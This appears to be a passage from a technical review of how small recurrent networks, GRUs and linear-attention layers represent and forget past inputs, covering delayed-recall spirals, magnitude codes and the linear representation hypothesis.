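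The random code uses much less of the state's precision. Its 17 tokens amount to about 265 bits, or 0.27 bits per neuron, but it allows a simple readout and, unlike a list of token numbers, tolerates small errors. The distributed shift register lies between these two codes. White and colleagues designed it for binary sequences, and Frady and colleagues extended it to larger vocabularies. The extended version writes each token as a string of bits on neurons with values of $+1$ or $-1$, and at each step it shifts the strings to make room for the next. At 16 bits per token, 1,000 such neurons hold 62 tokens without cross-talk. However, Frady and colleagues found in simulations that a small amount of noise sharply reduced this capacity, while random codes could compensate for noise with additional neurons.

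## What arrangements do small recurrent networks learn when memory is short?

The capacity limits above describe what a state can hold at best. They leave open which arrangement training finds when the state is too small for the task. Sharma and colleagues investigated this with the delayed-recall task, mostly in networks with one input feature and two neurons, because one can plot their vectors $w_s$ in a plane. They compared three architectures:

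- The linear network has a linear recurrence and outputs $\langle v, h_t \rangle$, where $v$ is the readout vector.
- The "state space model" keeps the linear recurrence but passes the output through a ReLU. (It is far simpler than the language models of the same name.)
- The nonlinear network also applies a ReLU to the old state at every step.

Each input was 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. In most experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained between 100 and 1,000 networks per setting and examined those with the lowest loss. For some figures, they set the readout equal to the vector of the input that is due ($v = w_\tau$), while for others they trained it separately. Separate training distorts the regular pentagon that a feed-forward network learns for five features, but it hardly changes the arrangement of a single feature's ages.

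### The linear network learns a shrinking spiral

One linear network learned a delay of 3 from 50,000 sequences of 20 steps, with $p = 0.1$. Its loss fell in stages. At first, the vectors for all ages aligned with the readout, so every recent input raised the output. This reduced the task error and brought the average output closer to the average target, but the network couldn't distinguish the ages. After a plateau in the loss, the vectors separated in order of age and formed a spiral into the origin, with the largest response at age 3.

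The eigenvalues of $W_h$ show how this happened. After 12,500 training steps they were 0.83 and 0.13. With two positive real eigenvalues, a state can fade but can't circle the origin. Two real eigenvalues of a $2 \times 2$ matrix have to meet before they can become complex, and by step 14,700 they had moved to 0.63 and 0.52. By step 15,000 they were a complex pair, $0.59 \pm 0.13i$, which rotates the state in suitable coordinates. At step 17,500 the pair was $0.68 \pm 0.37i$, which turns the state by about 29° per time step and shrinks it to 0.77 of its size. An input therefore turns by about 86° before it is due.

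The spectral radius $\rho$ must stay below 1 so that expired inputs fade, but this also weakens inputs the network still needs. At $\rho = 0.77$, the due input still has 46 percent of its original size. With a bias, the best linear readout of this state would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.30, while the earlier bound for any linear recurrence with two neurons is 0.5.

To check that training had not missed a better arrangement, Sharma and colleagues fixed the trace and determinant of $W_h$, which set its eigenvalues, and trained the remaining parameters. They repeated this over a 300 by 300 grid of trace and determinant values, for delays of 2 and 4 and three levels of sparsity. The lowest loss always came from a shrinking spiral.

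For very sparse inputs, small and large turns worked about equally well. Replacing $W_h$ with $-W_h$ turns a rotation of 30° into one of 210°, or 150° the other way. This flips the vectors of odd ages but leaves the size of every response unchanged. With denser inputs, the networks tended to learn small turns, mainly because the mean correction favours positive responses at neighbouring ages. In the best network for a delay of 2 at $p = 0.3$, the mean correction lowered the loss by 0.35, compared with 0.48 from projection interference.

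### A harmless half of the plane

A ReLU at the output changes which arrangements are good. The network now outputs nothing when the reading is negative, so an isolated input causes no error as long as its vector points away from the readout. Sharma and colleagues call this half of the state space interference-free. For sparse inputs, the expected loss at one step of a long sequence is approximately

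$$p\nu\left[\left(\text{ReLU}(a_\tau) - 1\right)^2 + \sum_{s \neq \tau} \text{ReLU}(a_s)^2\right],$$

where $a_s$ is again the response to an input of age $s$ and $\nu$ the second moment of the active inputs.

The approximation assumes that at most one nonzero input is in the state at a time. How often this holds depends on $p$ and $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.8$, an input shrinks below 5 percent of its original size after 14 steps. The probability that two or more nonzero inputs arrive within 14 steps is 0.8 percent at $p = 0.01$ and 42 percent at $p = 0.1$. In tests on random networks, Sharma found that the formula was within 5 percent of the measured loss for most values of $\rho$ when $p$ was below 0.1.

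In the earlier example of a rotating state (45° per step, $\rho = 0.8$, delay 3), the ReLU removes the effects of the newest input, which was the largest source of error, and the input of age 6. This reduces the projection interference from 3.4 to 1.2 (in multiples of $p\nu$). If we also rescale the readout, the loss for sparse inputs is 0.54, compared with 0.77 for the linear readout.

The inputs of ages 2 and 4 still interfere because they lie within 90° of the readout. Turning the state by 90° per step fixes this:

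| Age $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, $\rho = 0.8$ | 0 | −1.56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Response, $\rho = 0.47$ | 0 | −4.53 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

No waiting input causes an error on its own. The first wrong output comes at age 7, when the input has turned through a full circle since it was due. A smaller $\rho$ makes that output negligible. With $\rho = 0.47$, the projection interference is about 0.002.

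Inputs can interfere with each other when they overlap in time. If the inputs of ages 1 and 3 have the same value, then with $\rho = 0.47$ the reading is −3.53 times that value, and the network outputs 0 instead of the due input. At $p = 0.1$, about one due input in ten is followed two steps later by another active input. A larger $\rho$ weakens this suppression but makes expired inputs last longer. Overlaps are rarer when inputs are sparser, so a smaller $\rho$ becomes the better compromise.

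### The transition from dense to sparse inputs

The trained networks followed this pattern. The table gives $\tau\theta$, the total turn between an input's arrival and the step when it is due, followed by $\rho$. Each entry comes from the best of 100 networks with a separately trained readout.

| Delay | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.03$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.4°, 0.67 | 274.0°, 0.56 | 267.9°, 0.46 | 180.4°, 0.45 | 272.8°, 0.35 |
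| 3 | 81.9°, 0.76 | 269.0°, 0.56 | 270.4°, 0.47 | 270.0°, 0.45 | 269.9°, 0.43 |
| 5 | 86.4°, 0.84 | 796.6°, 0.90 | 256.8°, 0.76 | 229.6°, 0.50 | 231.6°, 0.48 |
| 7 | 94.0°, 0.89 | 106.8°, 0.91 | 265.0°, 0.87 | 256.3°, 0.80 | 247.7°, 0.76 |

When every input is active, the networks don't use the harmless half-plane and learn nearly the same spiral as the linear network. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if the networks did use it, large negative responses would cancel the due input most of the time. The spectral radius rises with the delay, but $\rho^\tau$ stays between 0.42 and 0.45, so the due input shrinks to a similar size at every delay.

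With sparse inputs, the total turn is closer to 270° and $\rho$ is smaller. For a delay of 3, that works out to almost exactly 90° per step, as in the example. To test how abrupt the change is, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with a delay of 7 at each of 200 levels of sparsity and averaged the best 50 at each level. As sparsity increased, the total turn jumped from about 90° to about 270°, and $\rho$ began to fall at around the same point.

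Several entries don't fit this two-part description. For a delay of 2 and $p = 0.03$, the total turn is 180.4°, but this arrangement is also harmless because a new input points away from the readout and an input of age 1 lies at a right angle to it.

The more unusual turn of 796.6° amounts to about 159° per step, which is the same as turning by 21° in the opposite direction and flipping the sign. This is the dense spiral with every second vector reversed. The reversal makes about half the responses negative, so the ReLU removes them. This arrangement could be a compromise for inputs that are neither dense nor very sparse. In an earlier version of the sweep, Sharma found a band of intermediate sparsity where the best angle was unstable, and suspected a third strategy. Reversed spirals might explain this band, but neither work tests that.

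At a delay of 5, the total turn settles near 230° instead of 270°. The waiting inputs, which have ages 0 to $\tau - 1$, fit into a half-plane if they span at most 180°, which allows a turn of $180°/(\tau-1)$ per step. For a delay of 5, that is 45° per step and 225° in total, close to the trained value. The inputs that have just expired then cause most of the interference, because they follow the due input out of the half-plane before they have faded. At a delay of 7 and $p = 0.01$, the waiting inputs span about 212°, so at least one of them lies outside the harmless region. Sharma argues that five or more relevant ages can't avoid interference under a linear recurrence, because no stretched or rotated regular pentagon has only one corner above a horizontal line through its centre. However, the ages don't have to be spread around the whole circle like the corners of a pentagon.

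### Erasing inputs with a nonlinear recurrence

In a linear recurrence, an expired input only fades, which Sharma and colleagues call smooth forgetting. A ReLU inside the recurrence allows sharp forgetting. If both coordinates of the state are negative or zero, the ReLU sets them to zero and nothing carries over to the next step.

A small example shows how two neurons can use this for a delay of 3. Let new inputs enter along $(1, 0)$, and let

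$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (-1, 0).$$

An isolated input of value 1 then produces the following states:

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The input returns at full strength when it is due and is gone one step later. By the earlier argument about linearly independent vectors, a linear network would need four neurons for this. The matrix has spectral radius 1, so old inputs could persist in a linear network, but here the ReLU erases them. As before, the arrangement fails when inputs collide. If a second input of value 1 arrives just as the first is due, the state is $(-1, 0) + (1, 0) = (0, 0)$, and the network loses both.

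The trained nonlinear networks learned this type of arrangement when inputs were sparse. At a delay of 5 and $p = 0.01$, the best of 100 networks kept the waiting inputs in the harmless half-plane and only the due input outside it. The waiting vectors often lay in the quadrant where both neurons are positive, as in the example, because the ReLU leaves states there unchanged.

At longer delays, the two-neuron networks no longer forgot sharply. Sharma attributes this to the limited expressivity of two neurons. However, two neurons are enough for isolated inputs, because the example works for any delay $\tau$ of at least 2 if we replace the upper left entry of $W_h$ with $2\cos(180°/\tau)$. Either training didn't find such solutions, or they worked less well than others because collisions become more frequent as the delay grows.

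All of these sparse results come from sequences with very few nonzero inputs. Sharma and colleagues discarded sequences containing only zeros, because a network without biases already gets them right. Of the remaining 25-step sequences with $p = 0.01$, about 88 percent contain exactly one nonzero input. Many real tasks require a network to remember several things at once, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity over time may be a strong assumption.

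### How often training finds these arrangements

Selecting the networks with the lowest loss shows which arrangements are good, but not which ones a typical training run produces. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained 1,000 networks of each architecture at each of 12 combinations of delay and sparsity, and counted how many met a rough criterion for the expected arrangement. Depending on the combination, 11 to 31 percent of linear networks met it, as did 21 to 54 percent of those with a ReLU readout and 8 to 31 percent of nonlinear ones. Most training runs did not meet the criterion, perhaps because gradient descent has difficulty with only two dimensions.

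For networks with a ReLU readout, Sharma and colleagues' criteria required a total turn above 180° and $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1. These criteria exclude the best networks for delays of 2 and 3 whenever $p$ was 0.1 or less, because those networks had $\rho$ below 0.5. The required range of $\rho$ therefore probably understates how often training produces the sparse arrangement at short delays.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the delayed-recall task and the general question of how recurrent networks represent time, but withheld the original paper and disabled web access. The agents trained their own networks and wrote reports, which another AI model compared with ten findings from the paper. On average, the reports recovered 4.2 of the ten. They did better on linear networks and on the trade-off between features and time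 than on nonlinear networks, and rarely explained how nonlinear networks suppress expired inputs. This gives some independent support to the findings the agents recovered. The missing ones are not evidence against the paper, because the agents spent much of their effort improving memory performance instead of studying the mechanism.

### Fewer features for longer delays

With several input features, a network must also decide which of them to remember. Sharma and colleagues trained two-neuron nonlinear networks on five features, each slightly less important than the one before, with $p = 0.01$. Without a delay, the best network arranged all five in the pentagon known from feed-forward networks. With longer delays it kept fewer:

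| Delay | Features kept | Ages per feature | Vectors in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The number of vectors stays between four and six, so features and time seem to draw on the same limited space.

Sharma and colleagues call the strategy all-or-none, since the network keeps a feature for all $\tau + 1$ steps or doesn't represent it at all. Part of this follows from the task. A network can't output an input it has already lost, and an input it drops before the due step only causes interference. It is more informative that the networks dropped whole features instead of storing all five weakly. Which feature survives depends partly on chance, because the importances differ by only a few percent. The most important feature survived most often, but another sometimes took its place. Shi and colleagues conclude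 that a count of features means little without specifying what the network has to do with each.

Sharma and colleagues compare these results with two theories of human working memory. In slot theories, memory has a limited number of separate places for items, while in resource theories all items share a limited capacity, so each gets less as their number grows. They find elements of both, because each age has its own direction, like a slot, but all the directions compete for the same space.

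The delayed-recall networks only loosely resemble either slots or a shared resource. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* tested a slot hypothesis in which an item stays in one subspace for as long as the network remembers it. In the delayed-recall networks, an item moves to a new direction at every step, which fits that study's alternative of memory organized by age. A resource that items share smoothly would suggest that precision declines gradually, but these networks dropped entire features.

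### Wider networks

Two dimensions are easy to plot but could be a special case, so Sharma and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks of widths 2, 5 and 10. The task had ten features and a delay of 2, which makes 30 feature-age pairs. They examined the best of 100 networks at each width. The two-neuron network kept two features, as in the previous experiment. The five-neuron network kept many more, with some interference, and the ten-neuron network represented all ten with almost no interference.

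The ten-neuron network's responses had the predicted signs. Each readout responded positively to its own feature at age 2, and nearly all other responses were negative or close to zero. So a harmless region also exists in higher dimensions, even though each input must avoid ten readouts instead of one.

The largest experiment used 1,000 networks with 100 neurons, 75 features and a delay of 2. Sharma and colleagues measured only two averages per network. The average response to features at the wrong age was negative in every network, while the average response to due features was positive in the best networks and negative in some of the worst. They suspect that training got stuck in those poor networks because a ReLU passes no learning signal back when its input is negative. With a leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through, no network had a negative average for due features.

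This is weaker evidence than the result at width 10. A negative average can include many positive responses. A network that returned every due input at full value would average 1, but the plotted averages reach only about 0.06, so even the best networks must have returned most features very weakly or dropped them. The experiment supports the predicted signs, but it doesn't show that a network of this width can recall 75 features.

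### Random delays

The harmless half-plane depends on a fixed delay. With a delay of 3, an input of age 2 is always waiting and an input of age 4 has always expired, so the network can assign each age a suitable position. If the delay varies, an input of age 4 may be waiting in one sequence, due in another and expired in a third.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with a delay of 0 to 10 steps, chosen at random for each sequence. After the delay, a cue switched on and the network had to start repeating the input sequence from its beginning. For each architecture, number of features (one to seven) and level of sparsity (five in all), they trained 500 two-neuron networks and plotted the best.

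In many of these networks, a feature's vectors lay along a line and shrank towards the origin as the feature aged, rather than forming a spiral. A vector's direction mainly identified the feature, and its length partly encoded the feature's age. The networks represented more features than under long fixed delays, but several features often shared a line, and there were usually only two or three main directions. With a ReLU readout and very sparse inputs, five features again formed a pentagon.

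Sharma and colleagues call these results preliminary, since two neurons can't solve the task perfectly and other versions of it might lead to other solutions. Earlier studies of random delays found that networks settle into persistent states that hold an item until the cue, but Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of this. This is probably because their task requires tracking the order of a whole sequence, which a single unchanging state can't do.

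## Do recurrent networks store past inputs as directions or as magnitudes?

In the random-delay networks, a feature's vectors often lay along one line, so their magnitude partly encoded how long ago the feature appeared. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case in networks trained to repeat a sequence. The smallest of these networks seem to use the same direction for a token at every position and encode the position in the vector's magnitude.

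### The task and two linear hypotheses

In the repeat task, a network reads one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker that starts the output phase. It then has to output the tokens in their original order, with each output becoming the next input (autoregressive feedback).

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

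where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The network computes the candidate state $u_t$ and the gates $z_t$ from the current input and the previous state. A gate of 0 keeps the old value of a neuron, and a gate of 1 replaces it. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six widths. The average share of test sequences repeated without any error was 95 percent at width 48, 97 percent at width 64 and 100 percent at larger widths.

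The network's state after the last token must contain all the information about the input that is available when the output phase begins. The researchers first guessed that this state has a separate linear subspace for each position. If so, and the network reads the letters d, i, g in one run and b, o, x in another, copying the contents of the position 2 subspace from the second state into the first should make the network output d, o, g. To find the subspaces, they trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to at most one position, while keeping the GRU's weights fixed.

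Their second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network with feedback, because after outputting a token d, it can find the stored pair that starts with d and output the other member. Pairs alone aren't enough when a token repeats, because the same token can then start two different pairs, as a does in the sequence a, b, a, c.

Both hypotheses failed for the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the gates of these networks closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on. This suggested a third hypothesis, that the networks encode position by scale. They call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

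### How a magnitude code works

Take two tokens with the directions $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$, and store the first, second and third token at scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B then gives the state

$$h = 1 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.01 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.1,\ 1.01).$$

To read the sequence, take the dot product of the state with each token's direction, output the token with the highest score, subtract its contribution and continue:

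1. The scores are 0.1 for A and 1.01 for B, so the first token is B. Subtracting $1 \cdot B$ leaves $(0.1, 0.01)$.
2. Now A has the higher score. Subtracting $0.1 \cdot A$ leaves $(0, 0.01)$.
3. The last token is B.

No linear subspace of this state holds the second token alone. Changing the first token from B to A changes the state by $(1, -1)$, and making the same change to the second token changes it by $(0.1, -0.1)$. The second vector is a tenth of the first, so any linear map unaffected by the first change is also unaffected by the second.

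A linear classifier with a threshold doesn't help either. With these two tokens the coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the first coordinate contains all the information. The second token is A if this coordinate is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11, and B if it is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. In order of size, the groups alternate, so no single threshold separates them. (The first token is easy to read, since it is A exactly when the coordinate is above 0.5.)

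The gates can produce these different scales. If each candidate state depends only on its own token, the weight of token $j$ in the final state is its gate value $z_j$ times the product of $1 - z_t$ over all later steps. Gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give weights of 0.891, 0.099 and 0.01, close to our example. A constant gate of 0.1 would give weights of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1, which are too similar to separate the tokens by magnitude.

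The scales can be closer together. In a hand-built version, Csordás and colleagues multiplied the scale by 0.4 at each step and trained only the token vectors and the readout. The scales of all later tokens then add up to at most $0.4/(1 - 0.4) \approx 0.67$ times the current one, so the current token contributes the most to the sum. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

Numerical precision limits how many layers fit. At a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. In the 16-bit format bf16, adding less than about 0.002 to a number just below 1 may not change it. The GRUs still learned the task easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that several neurons hold redundant information and compensate for each other's errors.

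### Testing the three hypotheses

To test the magnitude hypothesis, the researchers replaced the token at position $j$ by editing the state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

They learned a vector $e$ for each token and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, again without changing the GRU. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then output exactly the intended sequence.

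| Width | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 reduced the success of the magnitude edit to 21 percent, so the learned scaling was important. The paper's introduction lists width 128 among the networks with a subspace for each position, but the results don't support this, because even pairs worked only about half the time at that width.

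The first and last columns aren't fully comparable, because the single-token test replaced about half of the positions at once and the magnitude test replaced only one. But the pair test also replaced one token at a time, and it failed at widths 48 and 64.

The magnitude edit also succeeds in wide networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success does not by itself show that a network uses a magnitude code. It works in those networks because $s_j$ contains a separate scale for every neuron and can therefore change a vector's direction. For example, if one neuron's scale goes through 1, 0.5 and 0.25 while another's goes through 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a token vector of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.1)$ and then $(0.25, 0.01)$, and its angle falls from 45° to about 11° and then 2°. With many neurons, such scales can imitate the wide networks' gates, which close sharply and at different times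 for different neurons. The failure of linear methods at small widths is stronger evidence for a magnitude code.

To test whether that failure came from a weak search for subspaces, Csordás and colleagues trained control GRUs that received no feedback during the output phase. At width 64, these networks solved the task perfectly, and the same search found pair subspaces that worked 95 percent of the time, while the magnitude edit worked only 41 percent of the time. Linear probes trained to read the whole sequence at once from the final state showed a similar contrast, succeeding on 89 percent of sequences without feedback but only 1 percent with it.

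The researchers also trained new decoders on the states of the width-64 networks with feedback. A decoder with feedback recovered 98 percent of the sequences, compared with 25 percent for a recurrent decoder without feedback and 4 percent for a small feed-forward network.

Csordás and colleagues argue that the small networks learn this code because it needs fewer directions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would require 270 directions (they say 300), while a magnitude code needs only 30. This can't be the whole explanation, because the control network stored the same sequences in 64 dimensions without a magnitude code. Nine seven-dimensional subspaces fit into that width, and 30 tokens can share seven dimensions if their directions overlap. More likely, feedback makes the magnitude code usable and gradient descent then finds it more easily than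 nine small subspaces, but the experiments don't test this.

### What the counterexample refutes

Lewis Smith's post *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) introduced the distinction between the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions) and the weak form (some are). A single feature that is not a direction would refute the strong form, and "which token was at position 2" in the small GRUs is a good candidate. It does not refute the weak form, since the wide GRUs in the same study have linear subspaces for each position, and even the magnitude code uses a direction to identify the token. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly calls the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

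What the magnitude code violates depends on how we state the linear representation hypothesis. We can treat "token $i$ at position $j$" as a feature with the value 1 when it is present, and give it the vector $s_j e_i$, where $s_j$ is now a single number. The state in our example is a sum of such vectors, so it satisfies the definition of linear representation that we have used so far. But it fails linear accessibility, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* treats as the second part of the hypothesis. By the two-part definition from the beginning, an ideal magnitude code is an extreme case of non-linear superposition, because the vectors for one token at different positions are parallel and a nonlinear decoder can still recover every feature.

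I think this describes the representation better than calling it a wholly different kind does, at least for the idealized code. The trained GRUs fit this description only approximately, but the magnitude edit adds the same vector whatever the other tokens are, and it usually works.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* proposes a definition under which the GRUs are a clear counterexample. One fixes the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and then tests whether a linear map recovers the feature to a stated accuracy. The result depends on the GRU's width, since linear probes recover 1 percent of sequences at width 64 and 99 percent at width 1,024 with the same task and architecture.

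### The sparse-limit proof

Sharma and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about nonlinear recurrent networks, since they prove that features have linear directions when inputs are sparse enough. A ReLU preserves positive scaling, so if all other inputs are zero, a single input $x \geq 0$ gives the state $x\,w_s$ $s$ steps later, where the fixed vectors are defined by $w_0 = w_x$ and $w_s = W_h\,\text{ReLU}(w_{s-1})$.

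Sharma and colleagues write that the result also relies on defining the state before the ReLU. That definition seems unnecessary for a single nonnegative input, because the state after the ReLU is $x\,\text{ReLU}(w_s)$, which is also a multiple of a fixed vector.

The proof no longer applies with two inputs. In the earlier two-neuron network for a delay of 3, a new input of 1 cancels an input of 1 that is due, and the state stays at zero. One step later, the separate vectors for ages 4 and 1 are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so a linear sum would predict $(1, 1)$ instead of zero. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear recurrence breaks linear representation outside the sparse limit. They also argue from related results, but do not prove, that trained nonlinear networks forget old inputs and so rarely hold two at once.

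The proof is consistent with the GRU results. It assigns a vector to each age, but vectors for different ages can point in the same direction. If $W_h$ multiplies everything by 0.8 and $w_x$ has no negative entries, the vectors differ only in length, and the proof still holds.

### Why the learned codes might differ

Sharma and colleagues' fixed-delay networks nevertheless learned different directions for different ages. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

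| | Repeat task (GRU) | Delayed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One of 30 tokens at every step | Numbers between 0 and 1, often mostly zeros |
| Output | Whole sequence, after it ends | Each input after a fixed delay |
| Feedback of outputs | Yes, except in the control | No |
| Recurrence | Gates that can change at each step | One fixed matrix, with or without a ReLU |

Only feedback was tested separately, and the GRUs needed feedback to use a magnitude code. The effects of the other differences are conjecture, though there are reasons to expect each to matter.

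Whether the inputs vary in value probably affects whether a network stores them as directions or as magnitudes. If two ages share a direction and the first age's vector is ten times as long as the second's, an input of 0.1 at the first age produces the same state as an input of 1 at the second. A network that must return the value of each input can't also use length to mark its age. A token is either present or absent, so the length of its vector can encode its position.

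Input density could matter because peeling off the layers reveals the order of the tokens. In the repeat task every position is filled, so the order also gives each token's position. If most steps were empty, the network would have to measure the absolute size of each layer to determine when an input arrived.

A linear recurrence that shrinks the state makes the newest input the largest, but the repeat task needs the oldest input first. Gates that close as the sequence proceeds help solve this by putting the layers in the right order. However, gates don't seem necessary for encoding an input's age partly by magnitude, since Sharma and colleagues' random-delay networks did so without them. Those networks had to repeat a sequence from its beginning, which suggests that the task matters as much as the architecture.

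### Later evidence for a mixed code

The most direct follow-up found both magnitudes and directions. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, with 128 units per layer. It had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). When a phoneme arrived, the network's state changed most at the start of a word and less at later positions, as a magnitude code predicts. The direction of the change also depended on position, and for the same phoneme it was similar at neighbouring positions and nearly orthogonal at distant ones.

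This difference in direction could come from the surrounding phonemes, so Momeni and colleagues tested it with interventions. They compared the earlier magnitude edit with a "spiral" edit, whose scale decays and whose direction rotates by a fixed angle per position in each of many planes. The spiral edit turned real words into made-up ones 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the magnitude edit and 17 percent for the best subspace edit. For turning made-up words into real ones, the figures were 93, 90 and 23 percent.

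The edits received only the position and the old and new phonemes, so the spiral's advantage can't come from information about the surrounding phonemes. The spiral also has fewer parameters than the original magnitude edit. Its advantage was largest from the fourth position onwards, where the scales have become small and similar.

The spiral resembles the shrinking spirals of the delayed-recall networks, except that the first input is now the largest. These results come from a single trained network, so they don't show how the code changes with width. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation per position grows towards a right angle in larger networks. Such growth would connect the small GRUs, which reuse directions, with the large ones, which have a separate subspace for each position.

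In recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences, the change in the neural response from one phoneme to the next became smaller at later positions in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. The data were too limited to test for rotation, and the decline doesn't show that the brain uses magnitude to read position.

The evidence for magnitude codes is weaker in transformers. Attention heads move information between tokens, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined heads that write a token's position into the activations. The magnitude of their output correlated only weakly with position. Position instead appeared as a point on a smooth curve in two fixed dimensions.

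*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a possible reason for networks to favour directions. Many transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, which removes information stored in the overall length. But rescaling would not rule out a magnitude code, because it leaves the ratio between the layers of a state such as $(0.1, 1.01)$ unchanged. One decoder that Csordás and colleagues built for the GRU states rescales its input before reading each token, and it recovered 97 percent of the sequences at width 64. They suspect that magnitude codes can also arise in transformers and state-space models, but tested only GRUs.

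## Does the account hold for large recurrent language models?

Most large language models are transformers, which avoid a fixed-size hidden state by keeping separate vectors for every past token. Several newer architectures, such as linear attention and the state-space model Mamba, return to a fixed-size state because it reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The limit on state size should therefore affect them as it does the small recurrent networks, although their states contain hundreds of thousands of numbers instead of two.

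### What a transformer keeps

An attention layer computes three vectors for each token. The key determines which later tokens can find it, the value is what it passes on to them, and the query determines what it looks for among earlier tokens. In a transformer, the output at step $t$ is a weighted average of all the values so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \leq t} \frac{e^{\langle q_t, k_i \rangle}}{\sum_{j \leq t} e^{\langle q_t, k_j \rangle}}\, v_i.$$

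This operation, softmax attention, requires the layer to keep every key and value, so the layer's memory grows with the text. A layer with 16 heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) and 128-dimensional keys and values adds $2 \cdot 16 \cdot 128 = 4{,}096$ numbers per token. The recurrent layers that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) tests have the same number and size of heads but hold 262,144 numbers regardless of the text's length. The transformer layer exceeds this after 64 tokens.

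Older tokens therefore don't have to share dimensions with newer ones, which is why Sharma and colleagues consider memory less of an issue for transformers. But each token's vector has a fixed width and may have to hold many features of the text, so a transformer can have spatial superposition at any text length. Longer texts may increase it. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that in two pretrained language models, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rose steadily with a token's position.

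### Cross-talk in linear attention

Linear attention removes the exponentials and the normalization. The weight of each value is then just $\langle k_i, q_t \rangle$, and the layer no longer needs the individual keys and values. It can add them up in one matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{i \leq t} \langle k_i, q_t \rangle\, v_i.$$

The outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the product of entry $a$ of the value and entry $b$ of the key. If all keys have length 1 and the query equals the key $k_j$, the layer returns

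$$S_t k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \langle k_i, k_j \rangle\, v_i,$$

which is the value we want plus cross-talk from every overlapping key.

Softmax attention can suppress this cross-talk because it applies a nonlinear function to each key's score before it adds up the values. Suppose two unit-length keys have a dot product of 0.6 and the query is ten times the first key. The scores are 10 and 6, so the softmax weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. Linear attention would weight the second value 0.6 times as much as the first, and any later nonlinearity would receive only their weighted sum.

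In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) applied the counting argument to this memory. If a layer stores more associations than its keys have dimensions, some keys must overlap and cause retrieval errors. They tested this with 64-dimensional keys and sequences of 20 to 600 pairs, each with a different key. Linear attention began to accumulate errors at about 60 pairs. When they mapped the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions, errors appeared near those numbers of pairs instead.

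However, the test measured the squared error of the retrieved vector, which counts even small amounts of cross-talk. A language model only needs the correct token to score highest, so it may be able to use many more associations than it has key dimensions.

### Overwriting and forgetting

A memory that only adds can't correct an outdated entry. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed the delta rule. Before writing, the layer reads what the state already returns for the new key, and then it stores only the difference:

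$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

The network computes the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. A forget gate instead multiplies the entire old state by a number $\alpha_t$, also between 0 and 1, before adding the new pair.

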